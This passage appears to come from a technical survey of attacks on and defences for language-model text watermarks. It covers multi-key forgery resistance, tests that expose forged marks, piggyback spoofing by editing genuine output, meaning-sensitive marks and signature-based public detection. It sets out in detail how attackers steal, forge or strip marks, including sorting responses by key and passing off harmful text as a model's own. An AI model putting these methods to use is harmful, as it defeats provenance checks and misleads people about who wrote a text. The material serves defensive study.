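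The same doubt applies to a larger version of SEEK with a 16-token context. Shen and colleagues did not test it for forgery because they thought an attacker could not easily collect enough samples, but SelfHash once seemed safe for a similar reason.

### Using more than one key

A provider can instead use several keys and pick one at random for each response, which makes the pattern harder for a forger to see. In the earlier example with δ = 2, "good" followed "very" 4% of the time in ordinary text and about 11% of the time when it was green. If the provider mixes three keys and "good" is green under only one of them, the overall frequency is about 4.8%, hardly above normal. The detector checks a text against each key separately, so a forgery that mixes words favoured by different keys gets only a weak score under any one of them.

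*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* tested a red-green mark in Llama-2-7B with different numbers of keys. An attacker who collected 2.2 million tokens and applied the 2024 stealing method succeeded 91% of the time against one key and 13% against three. With more than seven keys, the success rate was close to zero.

But the extra keys made removal easier. Each key favours different words, so their effects largely cancel out across many answers to the same question. An attacker can use these answers to estimate the model's unmarked word probabilities and choose words accordingly. With more than seven keys, this removed the mark in over 97% of attempts, and the text stayed fluent because it closely followed those probabilities. The study found no obvious number of keys that prevents both attacks. It recommends limiting how fast users can send queries, which hinders both, as well as watching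 for unusual activity and verifying users' identities.

More keys also give unmarked text more chances to match one of them. If a detector tries seven keys, each with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it wrongly flags almost 0.7% of unmarked texts. Each key needs a rate of about one in 7,000 to bring the overall rate back to one in 1,000. With γ = 0.25 and 400 tokens, this raises the required number of green tokens only slightly, from about 127 to 132. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) goes further and uses multiple keys to expose forgeries during detection.

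A provider could instead use one key at a time and replace it on a schedule. Within each period, repeated answers to the same question would all carry the same bias, so averaging them would not remove the mark. But the provider would have to replace the key often, because in the 2024 study the success of attacks on SelfHash levelled off at around 10,000 responses, which an attacker with API access could collect in a day or less if the provider set no limit.

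Replacing the key daily would leave the detector with 365 keys after a year. Keeping the overall false positive rate at one in 1,000 would then require about 139 green tokens in a 400-token text, and each check would take 365 passes. The provider needs the old keys to recognise text from earlier periods. As long as the detector accepts them, a forger who has learned the pattern of a retired key can still write text that the detector will flag.

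## Can a forged watermark be recognised?

An attacker who learns a watermark by studying watermarked text learns it imperfectly, and the errors can show in the forged text. So a provider that cannot stop attackers from learning its watermark may still be able to distinguish forged text from its own model's output, even when both pass the ordinary detector.

### Accepting only one key

Mixing several keys blurs the pattern a forger sees. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues also use the mixture to expose forgeries:

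1. The provider draws r secret keys.
2. For each response, the system picks one key at random and marks the text with that key alone.
3. To check a text, the detector tests it against all r keys, using the same threshold for each.
4. If it finds no key, the provider concludes that its model did not write the text. One key means the text is genuine, and two or more suggest a forgery.

A forger tends to trigger several keys because the words that stand out in a mixture are green under several of them. Take four keys with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, as in the "very good" example, where the mark makes a green word about 2.85 times as common as usual and a red word 0.39 times. A word that is green under only one of the four keys appears (2.85 + 3 × 0.39) / 4, or about 1.0, times as often as in ordinary text, so the forger cannot find it by counting. A word that is green under two keys appears 1.6 times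 as often. If the forger writes with words that are green under two or more keys, about 55% of the tokens at those positions will be green under each of the four keys, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Aremu and colleagues tested this with the counting attack from the 2024 stealing study. In one experiment, a 13-billion-parameter Llama model produced text with the SelfHash mark, and Mistral-7B learned the mark and answered harmful requests. A forgery counted as successful if the detector accepted it and its content was harmful. The overall false positive rate was 1%. The table compares the new rule with a looser one that accepts a text if any key is present. The last column gives a theoretical limit, explained below.

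| Number of keys | Success if any key is enough | Success if exactly one key is required | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% | 42% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% | 39% |

With four keys, mixing alone reduced the success rate from 75% to 51%, and also rejecting texts that triggered several keys reduced it to 21%. The difference comes from the 30% of attempts that produced harmful text triggering at least two keys. These failures can alert the provider to a forgery, whereas a failed forgery of a single-key mark looks like any other unmarked text. If a forger released ten texts and each had a 30% chance of triggering several keys, there would be about a 97% chance that at least one did.

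Four keys worked about as well for three other red-green marks, reducing attackers' success from 77–87% to 15–23% on the same requests. The rule worked even better against distillation, reducing success from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another.

The best-known result, a drop in the forgery success rate from 100% to 2%, comes from a small test on images. The test used Tree-Ring, a watermark that puts a ring-shaped pattern into the random noise from which an image generator starts. The attacker averages many marked images to extract the pattern and adds it to other pictures. With four keys, averaging 200 or more images mixed the patterns, and only 2% of the forgeries passed. With just five images, 45% passed, probably because so few images sometimes contained mainly one key's pattern, though these forgeries also looked worse. Extra keys don't stop other attacks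 that can forge Tree-Ring's mark from a single image, because that image contains only one key's pattern.

### Where the 1/r limit comes from

An earlier version of the paper put the forger's chance of success at no more than 1/r, or 25% with four keys. Symmetry does give this limit for the chance that one particular key is the only one detected. If the forger cannot tell the r keys apart, each key is equally likely to be the only one detected. No two of these events can happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and each is at most 1/r.

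But the forger does not need to trigger a particular key, since the detector accepts any of them. The forger's chance of success is therefore the sum of the probabilities for the r keys, and symmetry allows that sum to reach 100%. Someone who copies a genuine response picked at random will trigger exactly one key nearly every time, without knowing which. The 1/r limit would apply only if the provider had other evidence of which key the text should carry.

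The latest version replaces 1/r with a limit that also assumes independence. If each key has a probability p of being detected in the forgery, and the results for different keys are independent, the chance of finding exactly one is

r·p·(1 − p)^(r−1)

This is greatest when p = 1/r, where it equals (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). The limit is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below about 37% however many keys the provider adds. The much lower success rates with eight keys are therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

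Real forgeries do not always meet the assumption. With Mistral-7B as the provider's model and two keys, 53% of SelfHash forgeries and 56% of fixed-list forgeries succeeded, slightly above the 50% limit. The limit applies to all accepted texts, but these figures count only the harmful ones, so the real excess is probably larger.

### False alarms and mixed documents

As with any multi-key mark, the chance of a false alarm rises with the number of keys. If each key has a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the overall rate for r keys is 1 − 0.999^r, or about 0.4% for four keys and 4.9% for fifty. The new rule can also misjudge genuine responses. With fifty keys, a genuine response would match at least one of the other 49 by chance 4.8% of the time, and the provider would suspect that its own model's response was forged.

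The remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the overall false positive rate at α, Aremu and colleagues give each key a rate of

1 − (1 − α)^(1/r)

For an overall false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the rate for each key must be about one in 4,000 with four keys and one in 50,000 with fifty, so a text needs only slightly more green tokens. The formula assumes that the keys' results are independent, but dividing α by the number of keys gives almost the same threshold without that assumption. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) also proves a bound on false positives that grows with the number of keys and shrinks as the text gets longer.

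The stricter threshold makes the detector miss a few more genuine texts. At an overall false positive rate of 1%, it missed 0% of them with one key and 3% with four. Paraphrasing removed the mark about as often as before, since each response still carries one key at full strength. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* describes an averaging attack that uses many answers to the same question to remove a multi-key mark. Aremu and colleagues did not report testing this attack.

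A bigger practical problem is that people combine answers. With four keys, two responses are marked with different keys three quarters of the time, so a report innocently assembled from two long answers will often contain two detectable marks. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector report "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of forgery. The same ambiguity helps people hide the origin of harmful text they obtained from the model, since pasting in a passage from another response may be enough to change the result from "genuine" to "requires review".

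### If the forger can sort the samples

The defence works only if the forger cannot tell which responses share a key. A forger who can sort responses by key can learn one key's pattern and ignore the rest. The provider must therefore choose a key separately for each response. If it gave each account its own key, all the responses a customer collected through one account would share a key.

Aremu and colleagues first tested an attacker who had examples labelled with the correct key, which in practice would probably require a leak. The attacker trained a classifier on the examples, used it to sort 10,000 new responses, and learned the mark from the largest group. With 100 labelled examples for each of four keys, the classifier was right 38% of the time and 6% of the forgeries succeeded. With 500, accuracy rose to 77% and forgery success to 59%. With 5,000, accuracy exceeded 90%, but forgery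 success levelled off at 65%, perhaps because the remaining sorting errors still mixed in responses marked with other keys.

The attacker did not need labels. In another test, an attacker who knew the watermarking scheme and the number of keys grouped responses by their word frequencies alone.

| Responses collected per key | Successful forgeries, SelfHash | Successful forgeries, fixed list |
|---|---|---|
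| 100 | 2% | 18% |
| 500 | 5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 57% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 62% |

Responses marked with the fixed list are easier to sort by key because each key favours the same words throughout a response, so responses with the same key have similar word frequencies. SelfHash's preferences depend on context, which makes this similarity harder to detect. An attacker who knew the scheme but had to estimate the number of keys succeeded against SelfHash up to 45% of the time. An attacker who did not know the scheme and used more general features succeeded at most 1% of the time with 5,000 responses per key. With 1,000 responses per key, however, that attacker succeeded 35% of the time when the number of keys also had to be estimated, so a provider should not rely on keeping its scheme secret.

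These results weaken the paper's main claim. Its abstract describes the defence as "provably forgery-resistant" however much marked text the attacker collects, provided the attacker cannot easily distinguish the keys. But collecting more text makes the keys easier to distinguish. At the prices in the 2024 stealing study, the 20,000 responses in the last row of the table would cost about $28. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover successful sorting, and that other attackers might exceed 65%.

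### Green tokens in familiar places

Even a forger who has learned a single key has learned it incompletely. Someone who has seen "one of the" thousands of times in marked text has a good idea which tokens are green after it, but must guess after a phrase that never came up. The genuine system computes the green list from the key, so it can favour green tokens equally well after common and rare phrases. Gloaguen and colleagues use this difference to test whether a text that has passed the watermark detector is a forgery.

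For each position t, the test records two numbers. The first, x_t, is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. The second, y_t, measures how common the token and its context are in ordinary writing. The provider does not have the forger's collection of marked text, so it estimates these frequencies from a large body of web pages. The test then computes the correlation between the two:

S = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)²)

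Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the text. In practice, the test uses ranks instead of raw frequencies and counts repeated contexts only once. A positive S means green tokens tend to appear in familiar contexts.

The correlation tends to be slightly negative in genuine text, because common phrases such as "as well as" are often so predictable that the watermark barely affects them. This baseline varies from text to text. When Gloaguen and colleagues used one average baseline for all texts, the test misclassified genuine text as forged more often than its stated error rate.

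They therefore produce a fresh baseline for each suspect text. The provider gives its model the first 25 tokens and lets it write a new marked continuation. If S is the correlation in the rest of the suspect text, S′ is the correlation in the new one, and T and T′ are their lengths, the test statistic is

Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

For genuine text, Z should behave like a standard normal variable. With 1,000 tokens on each side, the denominator is about 0.045, so a difference of about 0.12 between the correlations is significant at the 1% level. With 500 tokens on each side, the threshold rises to about 0.16.

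Gloaguen and colleagues ran the test on red-green watermarks forged by counting and by distillation. The table shows the share of forgeries it caught when set to wrongly flag 1% of genuine watermarked texts as forged.

| Forging method and context width | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, width 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting, width 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
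| Counting, width 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation, width 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation, width 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The rows do not show the effect of context width alone, because the mark at width 3 was stronger (δ = 4 instead of 2). A version of the test that takes less compute skips the new continuation and measures only how common the earliest token in the context is. It was properly calibrated only at width 3, where it caught 27% of forgeries at 500 tokens and 97% at 3,000.

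Gloaguen and colleagues made the longer texts in the table by joining several texts of at most 400 tokens each. The test is therefore better at exposing a campaign of forgeries than a single forged message. To combine texts, the provider needs a reason to think that they came from the same source, such as one account having posted them all. In a further experiment with different prompts, the test caught only 3% to 25% of forgeries at 200 tokens.

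At the 1% level, between 0% and 1% of genuine texts failed the test. This error rate stayed under control when up to a fifth of a 500-token text was human writing or when a paraphrasing model had rewritten the text, which matters because people often edit a model's answers. The error rate doesn't count forgeries that pass the test, so a text that passes may still be a forgery, especially if it is short.

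Jovanović and colleagues repeated the experiment on 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text's mark by counting. The test's error rate again matched its nominal level, and it caught forgeries about as well as it did for the earlier red-green schemes. They did not test forgeries made by distillation, an important gap because distillation later produced the highest reported success rates against SynthID-Text.

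The trace also appears in forgeries of watermarks other than red-green ones. For Gumbel-max sampling, the test caught about 90% of distilled forgeries at 500 tokens, but it also flagged about 2% of genuine texts instead of the nominal 1%. For the scheme with a long secret key sequence, detection was weaker and fell to 30% in the hardest setting Gloaguen and colleagues reported.

### Can a forger avoid leaving a trace?

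Forgeries become harder to detect only slowly as the forger collects more text. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained a distilled model on nine times as much data, the share of 1,000-token forgeries caught at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000 fell from 94% to 87%. Most of the extra text repeats phrases already in the training data, so the model still learns the mark unevenly. Forgeries were also not much harder to catch when the forger used the same language model as the provider, which suggests that the test detects gaps in the forger's knowledge of the mark rather than differences in writing style.

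A forger who noticed the problem could favour green tokens less strongly after familiar phrases. But the forger's guesses are best there, so the text would have fewer green tokens and be more likely to fail the ordinary detector. The forger could make up for this with longer texts, which also give the provider more evidence.

The test would be of little use against a forger who knew the watermark equally well in every context. A fixed green list does not vary with context, and Gloaguen and colleagues leave this scheme out of their extension because another study had shown that an attacker can forge it perfectly. They also suspect that attackers who learn the lists adaptively might avoid leaving the trace, and they offer no theoretical guarantee that the test will catch a forgery. De-Mark, which chooses its prompts to test particular tokens, is an obvious candidate for such an attack. *Could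 LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) mentions a newer adaptive method that can learn any watermark that works by reweighting the model's logits. The published results on the trace cover counting and distillation, so the test may not work as well against these adaptive attacks.

### A detector trained on the provider's own text

SynthID-Text comes with more than one kind of detector. The simpler one takes a weighted average of the tournament scores, and the provider can calculate how often an unmarked text will exceed a given threshold. The Bayesian detector instead learns what the scores look like in marked responses from the provider's model and in unmarked human text. As *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026) sets out, it combines them into the log-odds that a text is marked:

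log P(scores | marked) − log P(scores | unmarked) + log(prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that a text is marked before anyone looks at its scores. Suppose the scores are 1,000 times as likely in marked text as in unmarked text. If half of all submitted texts are marked, the probability that this one is marked is 99.9%. If only one in 100 is marked, the probability is about 91%.

In the test by Jovanović and colleagues, switching to the Bayesian detector cut the success rate of the forger with 90,000 responses from 15% to 5%. They explain that this detector looks for the mark and the particular model together. The provider used Llama-2-7B and the forger used Mistral-7B. The detector works from scores rather than words, so it presumably recognises a model by how strongly the tournament affects that model's choices in each round. *MirrorMark* (2026) reports that the detector learns part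 of this relationship by logistic regression.

The protection is a side effect, because the detector tests only whether text is marked or unmarked, not whether it is forged. It may be weaker against a forger who distils the provider's model, since the student model would learn some of that model's tendencies along with the mark. The 5% figure comes from a single counting attack, which Jovanović and colleagues had not adapted to this detector.

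A provider that gains this resistance can no longer calculate the false positive rate from the randomness of the key alone. Such calculated rates can be reliable on ordinary prose. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, checked them for several schemes on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the actual rates never exceeded the calculated ones. With a Bayesian detector, the provider has to set the threshold using sample texts, and the resulting rate may not hold for other kinds of writing, as with the failures Dao and colleagues found on Python code. The detector also needs marked responses from every model it is meant to recognise.

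Conformal calibration can restore part of the guarantee by comparing a text's score with the scores of n sample texts known to be unmarked. If k of them score at least as high, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), so a false positive rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 samples. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes this method for auditing compliance with the AI Act and adds a second p-value that compares the text with marked samples, so that the provider can limit false attributions and missed marks separately. The guarantee applies to texts drawn from the same population as the samples, but a forger can write text that resembles neither group.

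## What if the attacker edits genuine output instead of learning the watermark?

An attacker can make a model appear to have written something it didn't, without learning anything about the watermark, by taking text the model wrote and changing its meaning. A watermark that survives ordinary editing also survives these changes. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* calls this "piggyback spoofing". It needs only one answer from the model, whereas the counting attacks need thousands, and it works even on a perfectly non-extractable watermark.

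Suppose a model writes a 200-token visitor guide that includes the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays, entry is free and dogs are welcome." Someone then reverses the sentence's meaning by replacing three words: "The museum is closed on Mondays, entry is expensive and dogs are forbidden."

The edit barely changes the detector's score. This example assumes that each word is one token and that the guide carries the red-green mark from the first worked example, with γ = 0.25, 90 green tokens and a z-score of about 6.5. At a context width of 1, each replacement disturbs the scores of two tokens, so three replacements disturb six. On average, 45% of those tokens were green before the edit and 25% are green after it, so the text loses 6 × 0.20 = 1.2 green tokens. In the worst case, all six were green and turn red.

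| Context width | Scores disturbed | z after the edit, on average | z after the edit, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| 4 | up to 15 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Even in the worst case, z stays above the usual threshold of 4. At width 1, an editor could replace about 43 randomly chosen tokens out of the 200 before the average z fell to 4.

Adding text is easier still. If someone inserts s unmarked tokens into a marked text of l tokens, the expected score under a fixed green list falls from z to z·√(l/(l+s)). It stays above a threshold T as long as

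s/l ≤ (z² − T²) / T²

For the museum guide, this allows about 330 extra tokens, more than the model wrote in the first place.

*No Free Lunch* tested both kinds of edit. First, the researchers had GPT-4 change one or two words in texts that Llama-2-7B had written with a red-green mark, to make each text inaccurate or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the altered texts still had z-scores above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged that 92 were fluent and contradicted the original. In one example, changing Usain Bolt's eight Olympic gold medals to three lowered the z-score from 6.15 to 5.58. The researchers also inserted offensive words at random positions. In the median text, the mark survived insertions totalling more than 20% of the original length, or about 40 words in a 200-token text. Readers would probably recognise such a text as vandalised, so the fluent edits are the greater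 danger.

Tests that detect forgeries do not help against this attack. Gloaguen and colleagues designed theirs to find traces of a forger's incomplete knowledge of the watermark, and an edited text has no such traces because the model generated nearly all of it with the real key.

### Why one yes-or-no answer cannot do both jobs

A detector that is robust to editing still flags a marked text after someone changes up to k words, so it cannot also provide exact attribution, which would mean flagging only what the model wrote. Adding a single word, such as "not", can reverse a statement, so even with k = 1 the detector must flag some texts that contradict the model's own. A longer key or a better hash function would not change this. Lin and colleagues accept this consequence in their definition of unforgeability.

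The detector also cannot account for the editor's intentions. If the model wrongly wrote that the museum closes on Mondays and a reader corrected it, the result could be word for word the same as a malicious edit of a correct answer.

Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, found the same conflict between families of marking methods. With robust techniques, people can edit a text and the provider's mark stays on the result. Marks that nobody can forge, such as digitally signed metadata, are easy to remove, because copying and pasting the text may be enough. Puccetti describes robustness and reliability, which includes resistance to forgery, as "inherently in opposition" because human edits make a text more human-like. That explains why editing weakens detection, but not why robust marks can be forged.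 They can be forged because a detector that tolerates edits has to accept wording the model never produced.

Combining a watermark with signed metadata does not fully solve the problem. Puccetti points out that an attacker can strip the metadata and edit the text while keeping the watermark. Plain text usually has no signed metadata anyway. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks for both a watermark and tamper-evident signed metadata on images, audio, video and documents in formats that can hold metadata. It accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata.

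The contradiction depends on two assumptions that a designer can drop. One is that the detector gives a single yes-or-no answer. The other is that it measures an edit by the number of words changed, even though the change in meaning is what matters.

### Adding a second mark that breaks

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, drop the first assumption by putting two marks into every text. Their scheme, Cocktail, uses the same kind of tournament as SynthID-Text and splits its 30 rounds between two keys, one for a robust mark and one for a fragile mark. A token's score in the robust rounds depends on one preceding token, so an edit damages only a few scores. Its score in the fragile rounds depends on all the preceding text, so an edit damages the score of every later token.

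The detector checks for the robust mark first and reports no watermark if it is missing. If both marks are present, it reports that the text is intact, and if only the robust mark remains, it reports tampering. Both the generator and the detector convert the text to a standard form before hashing it, so invisible characters and look-alike letters do not cause the detector to report tampering.

Feng and colleagues tested the scheme on two small open models. They replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random, or had a language model reverse the text's sentiment by changing 5% to 30% of the words. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of intact texts, the detector caught 90% to 100% of the altered ones. When the researchers used the ordinary scores of four single-mark schemes to detect tampering, they caught at most 23%. Adding the second mark reduced robustness only slightly. After paraphrasing,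 the detector still attributed 79% to 92% of Cocktail's texts to the model, compared with 78% to 98% for the single-mark schemes. A provider can adjust the balance by giving one mark more rounds.

The fragile mark is weakest at the end of a text. An edit ten tokens before the end of a 300-token text damages only about 11 of the 300 fragile scores. If the sentence about Mondays comes last in the visitor guide, the detector might report that the altered version is intact, which is worse than an ordinary positive result because it presents the false wording as original. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest scoring the end of a text separately.

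False alarms are also likely in everyday use. Correcting a spelling mistake breaks the fragile mark just as reversing a claim does. So does quoting from the middle of an answer, because the detector no longer has the preceding text. A "tampered" result is therefore a reason to look for the original, but it doesn't show that anyone acted dishonestly.

The robust mark has a context width of only 1, so an attacker can learn it by counting words. Feng and colleagues expect that this attacker could not forge the fragile mark and that the detector would report tampering. That report would still be wrong, because it implies that the model wrote an earlier version of the text.

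### Letting the meaning choose the green words

Another way to reduce the conflict is to drop the second assumption and tie the mark to what the text says, so that paraphrasing preserves it and a reversal of meaning destroys it. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning*, proposed a method that works on a finished text:

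1. A small neural network, the mapping model, reads the whole text and gives every token in the vocabulary a number. Tokens with positive numbers are green.
2. A language model paraphrases the text, with the odds tilted towards green tokens.
3. To check a suspect text, the detector runs the mapping model on that text and measures the share of green tokens.

If an edit changes the meaning enough, the mapping model gives the detector a different green list, and the words that were green no longer count. The mapping model has to read the whole text because the last word can change the meaning. In the researchers' example, someone changes the last word of "K.G. is widely acknowledged as good" to "bad". If each green list depended only on the preceding words, every word before "bad" would keep its colour.

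An, Liu and colleagues train the mapping model on groups of three texts: an original x, a paraphrase x⁺ and a version with a different meaning, x⁻. Training minimises the average of

max(0, sim(f(x), f(x⁻)) − sim(f(x), f(x⁺)) + α)

f(x) is the set of numbers the mapping model produces for x, and α is a safety margin. sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets point in the same direction. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the original, the distorted version has 0.7 and α is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. The loss is zero only when the paraphrase's similarity to the original exceeds the distorted version's by at least α.

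The training data contained 8,201 news-style texts. Each had 16 paraphrases and three distorted versions: one with its sentiment reversed throughout, one with its sentiment reversed only in the second half, and one with hate speech inserted. In one example from the results, a watermarked article about a "lively" farmers' market had 72% green tokens. After an edit that described the market as "mediocre" and made similar changes elsewhere, 40% were green.

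The training rewards differences between green lists, which do not always translate into better detection. The same team therefore went on to train the mapping model on detection results directly. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, have the system generate a marked text, edit it in several ways and score the outcome. The reward is

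R = D(marked) + D(marked, paraphrased) − D(marked, sentiment reversed) − D(marked, hate speech inserted) − Σ|D(u) − 0.5|

D is the detection score, based on the probabilities the mapping model gives for a text's tokens being green. The sum runs over the unmarked original and its paraphrased, sentiment-reversed and hate-speech versions, each written as u. Without these terms, the mapping model could get a high reward by turning every token red whenever a text contained hate speech, which would make it a hate-speech detector. The terms penalise this by pushing the scores of unmarked texts towards 0.5, even after the same edits.

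Both studies measure success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and random guessing gives 50%. The AUC should be high for untouched and paraphrased texts. For texts whose meaning has been changed, an AUC near or below 50% means that the mark is generally gone. The ranges cover two language models and two collections of 200 texts.

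| Scheme | Untouched | Paraphrased | Sentiment reversed | Hate speech inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green, width 1 | 99–100% | 67–78% | 94–99% | 99–100% |
| Contrastive training | 96–99% | 67–81% | 29–38% | 19–34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95–98% | 95–100% | 25–37% | 1–5% |

Contrastive training made the mark sensitive to changes of meaning but left it about as fragile under paraphrasing as an ordinary red-green mark. Reinforcement learning largely fixed this fragility, but its detector seems to partly recognise paraphrasing itself. In three of the four settings, it separated paraphrased texts from unmarked ones better than it separated untouched marked texts. The researchers' own check also showed that the penalty terms reduced this kind of shortcut but did not eliminate it.

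AUC is an average, so it can hide failures that matter to a provider. Suppose that one reversed text in ten keeps its full mark and the other nine score so low that their AUC is 30%. The overall AUC would be 37%, which is within the range that reinforcement learning achieved for reversed sentiment. But a strict detector could still attribute a tenth of the reversed texts to the provider. Neither study reports how many altered texts pass at a fixed false positive rate.

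The bigger gap is that both studies tested much the same kinds of edit that they used in training, and neither tested purely factual changes. Changing eight gold medals to three, or a museum's opening hour to a later one, makes a text false without changing its tone. The mapping model began as a network for classifying the sentiment of tweets, so there is little reason to expect it to detect such changes without further training. In the reinforcement-learning paper, An, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow range of attacks, that the mapping model needs retraining for each language model, and that their reward ignores text quality.

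These schemes may also be vulnerable to extraction, because the mapping model serves as the watermark key, and anyone who has it can compute the green list for any text. In the contrastive-training paper, An, Liu and colleagues ran only a limited test of whether an attacker could learn the mark. They generated 5,000 marked versions of one text and checked how many of the most frequent tokens were green. The share was 53% to 66%, compared with 80% to 82% for an ordinary red-green mark. Picking tokens at random would give about 50%, since about half the vocabulary is green. This suggests that simple counting reveals less about their mark, but the test does not cover an attacker who trains a model on marked texts about many subjects.

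A mark that disappears when the meaning changes is also easy to remove on purpose. If someone uses the model to write propaganda and then adds a hateful sentence, the detector will probably find no watermark. The studies count this as a success because it protects the provider from blame for the added sentence, but readers also lose the evidence that a machine wrote the rest.

### Reading a mark as "the model was involved"

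A provider can avoid much of the problem by claiming less about what a watermark shows. Anthropic, for example, claims only that Claude was probably involved with a marked text at some point. By that standard, the altered museum guide is not a false positive, because the model wrote most of it.

This meets part of what EU law requires of a mark. The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 say that marking should let people distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content, and that text mixed with human writing still counts. But the guidelines also say that people should be able to verify where content came from, and knowing that the model was involved in an edited text doesn't show whether it wrote a particular disputed sentence.

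Under the weaker reading, the mark cannot establish who is responsible for a particular sentence. A provider cannot use it to show that its model did not write an offensive sentence, and a user who received dangerous advice cannot use it to show that the advice came from the model, because each can say that the other changed the words. Settling the dispute takes other evidence, such as a record of the conversation or a scheme that can recover the original wording. *No Free Lunch* therefore recommends against using a robust watermark alone as proof that content is authentic.

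AI involvement in a text is also a matter of degree, and detectors measure it poorly. Puccetti suggests that a law exempting merely assistive uses of AI needs a threshold for how much people must change before the AI's role counts as assistive, and uses half of the words as an admittedly arbitrary upper limit. But a word count cannot distinguish a student who asked a model to polish an essay from one who asked it to write the essay. Puccetti knows of no marking method that directly addresses this difference.

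Even the weaker reading depends on the watermark being non-extractable, because someone who has learned the mark can add it to text the model never handled.

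## Can digital signatures make a watermark unforgeable?

With most watermarks, anyone who has the key to check the mark can also write it. A digital signature separates these abilities by using a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message by computing a short string from the key and the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the string belongs to that message, but can't produce a valid string for a new one. Software companies sign their updates this way, so that computers can check where an update came from before installing it.

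A detector that needs only a public key would also let people test text without relying on the provider. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know whether a machine wrote a medical summary but doesn't want to send it to the provider. The provider may also have a conflict of interest. If it is accused in court of generating harmful text, nobody should have to trust the provider's own test.

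### Hiding a signature in the text

Plain text has no separate place for a signature, so Fairoze and colleagues hide the signature of one stretch of text in the wording of the next:

1. The model writes a short opening as usual.
2. The system computes a hash of the opening and signs it with the private key.
3. It adds error-correcting bits to the signature and combines the result with a second hash of the opening, which makes the bits look random.
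4. The model writes the rest of the text in short pieces, each of which has to carry the next one or two bits. The system hashes every draft of a piece and keeps the draft if the hash matches those bits. Otherwise, the model writes another draft.
5. To check a text, anyone with the public key hashes the pieces to read the bits, reverses step 3 and tests the signature against the opening.

All the hashes also use a random string from the public key. Without that string, nobody can feasibly tell marked text from ordinary text, provided each piece is unpredictable enough. When it is, the hash splits the plausible continuations into groups of almost equal probability, and the random-looking bits favour no group.

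Predictable passages are hard to watermark. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next word is almost certain to be "Rex", and if "Rex" has the wrong hash, further drafts will not help. The system therefore stops after a set number of drafts and keeps the closest one, and the error-correcting bits later correct the mistake. In the tests, allowing for two such mistakes lengthened the hidden string from 328 to 360 bits and made the slowest runs considerably faster.

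Fairoze and colleagues released their code and tested it mainly on Mistral 7B. One signature took up about 1,000 tokens with pieces of 16 characters and about 2,000 with pieces of 32. The model also had to discard drafts, on average half of them when a piece carried one bit and three quarters when it carried two. GPT-4 Turbo rated 250 texts per setting on a scale of 0 to 100, and the averages were between 27 and 40 for both marked and unmarked text. The scores varied so widely that this test could have missed a modest loss of quality. Detection took about 0.01 seconds when the program was given the signature's starting point. Otherwise it would have had to try every possible starting point.

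### The signature covers only the opening

The public key doesn't help a forger sign a new opening. But the signature covers only the opening, which in the tests was one piece long (16 or 32 characters), and not the thousand or more tokens that carry the signature. Anyone can write text that carries a given string of bits, because the public key contains everything needed to compute the hashes. A forger could therefore keep the 16 characters "The museum is op", continue with different text that carries the same signature, and pass the check.

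*Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the same team's first version of the scheme, describes a related attack in which someone replaces the pieces one at a time. It makes the attack harder by having each piece's hash depend on all the earlier pieces. A forger can then no longer replace a single piece, but can still rewrite everything after the opening in order.

The soundness theorem in the later version is consistent with this. It guarantees only that a flagged text shares a passage with some genuine output, and that this passage is the same length as the opening. Fairoze and colleagues say this means a forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion" of genuine tokens, but the theorem does not show that when openings are 16 or 32 characters long.

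A provider could sign a longer opening, but an ordinary signature applies only to the exact wording. If one character of the signed text changes, its hash changes and the signature no longer verifies. The text that carries the signature is almost as fragile. Each hash depends on all the earlier pieces, so changing one character makes about half the bits wrong in that piece and every later one.

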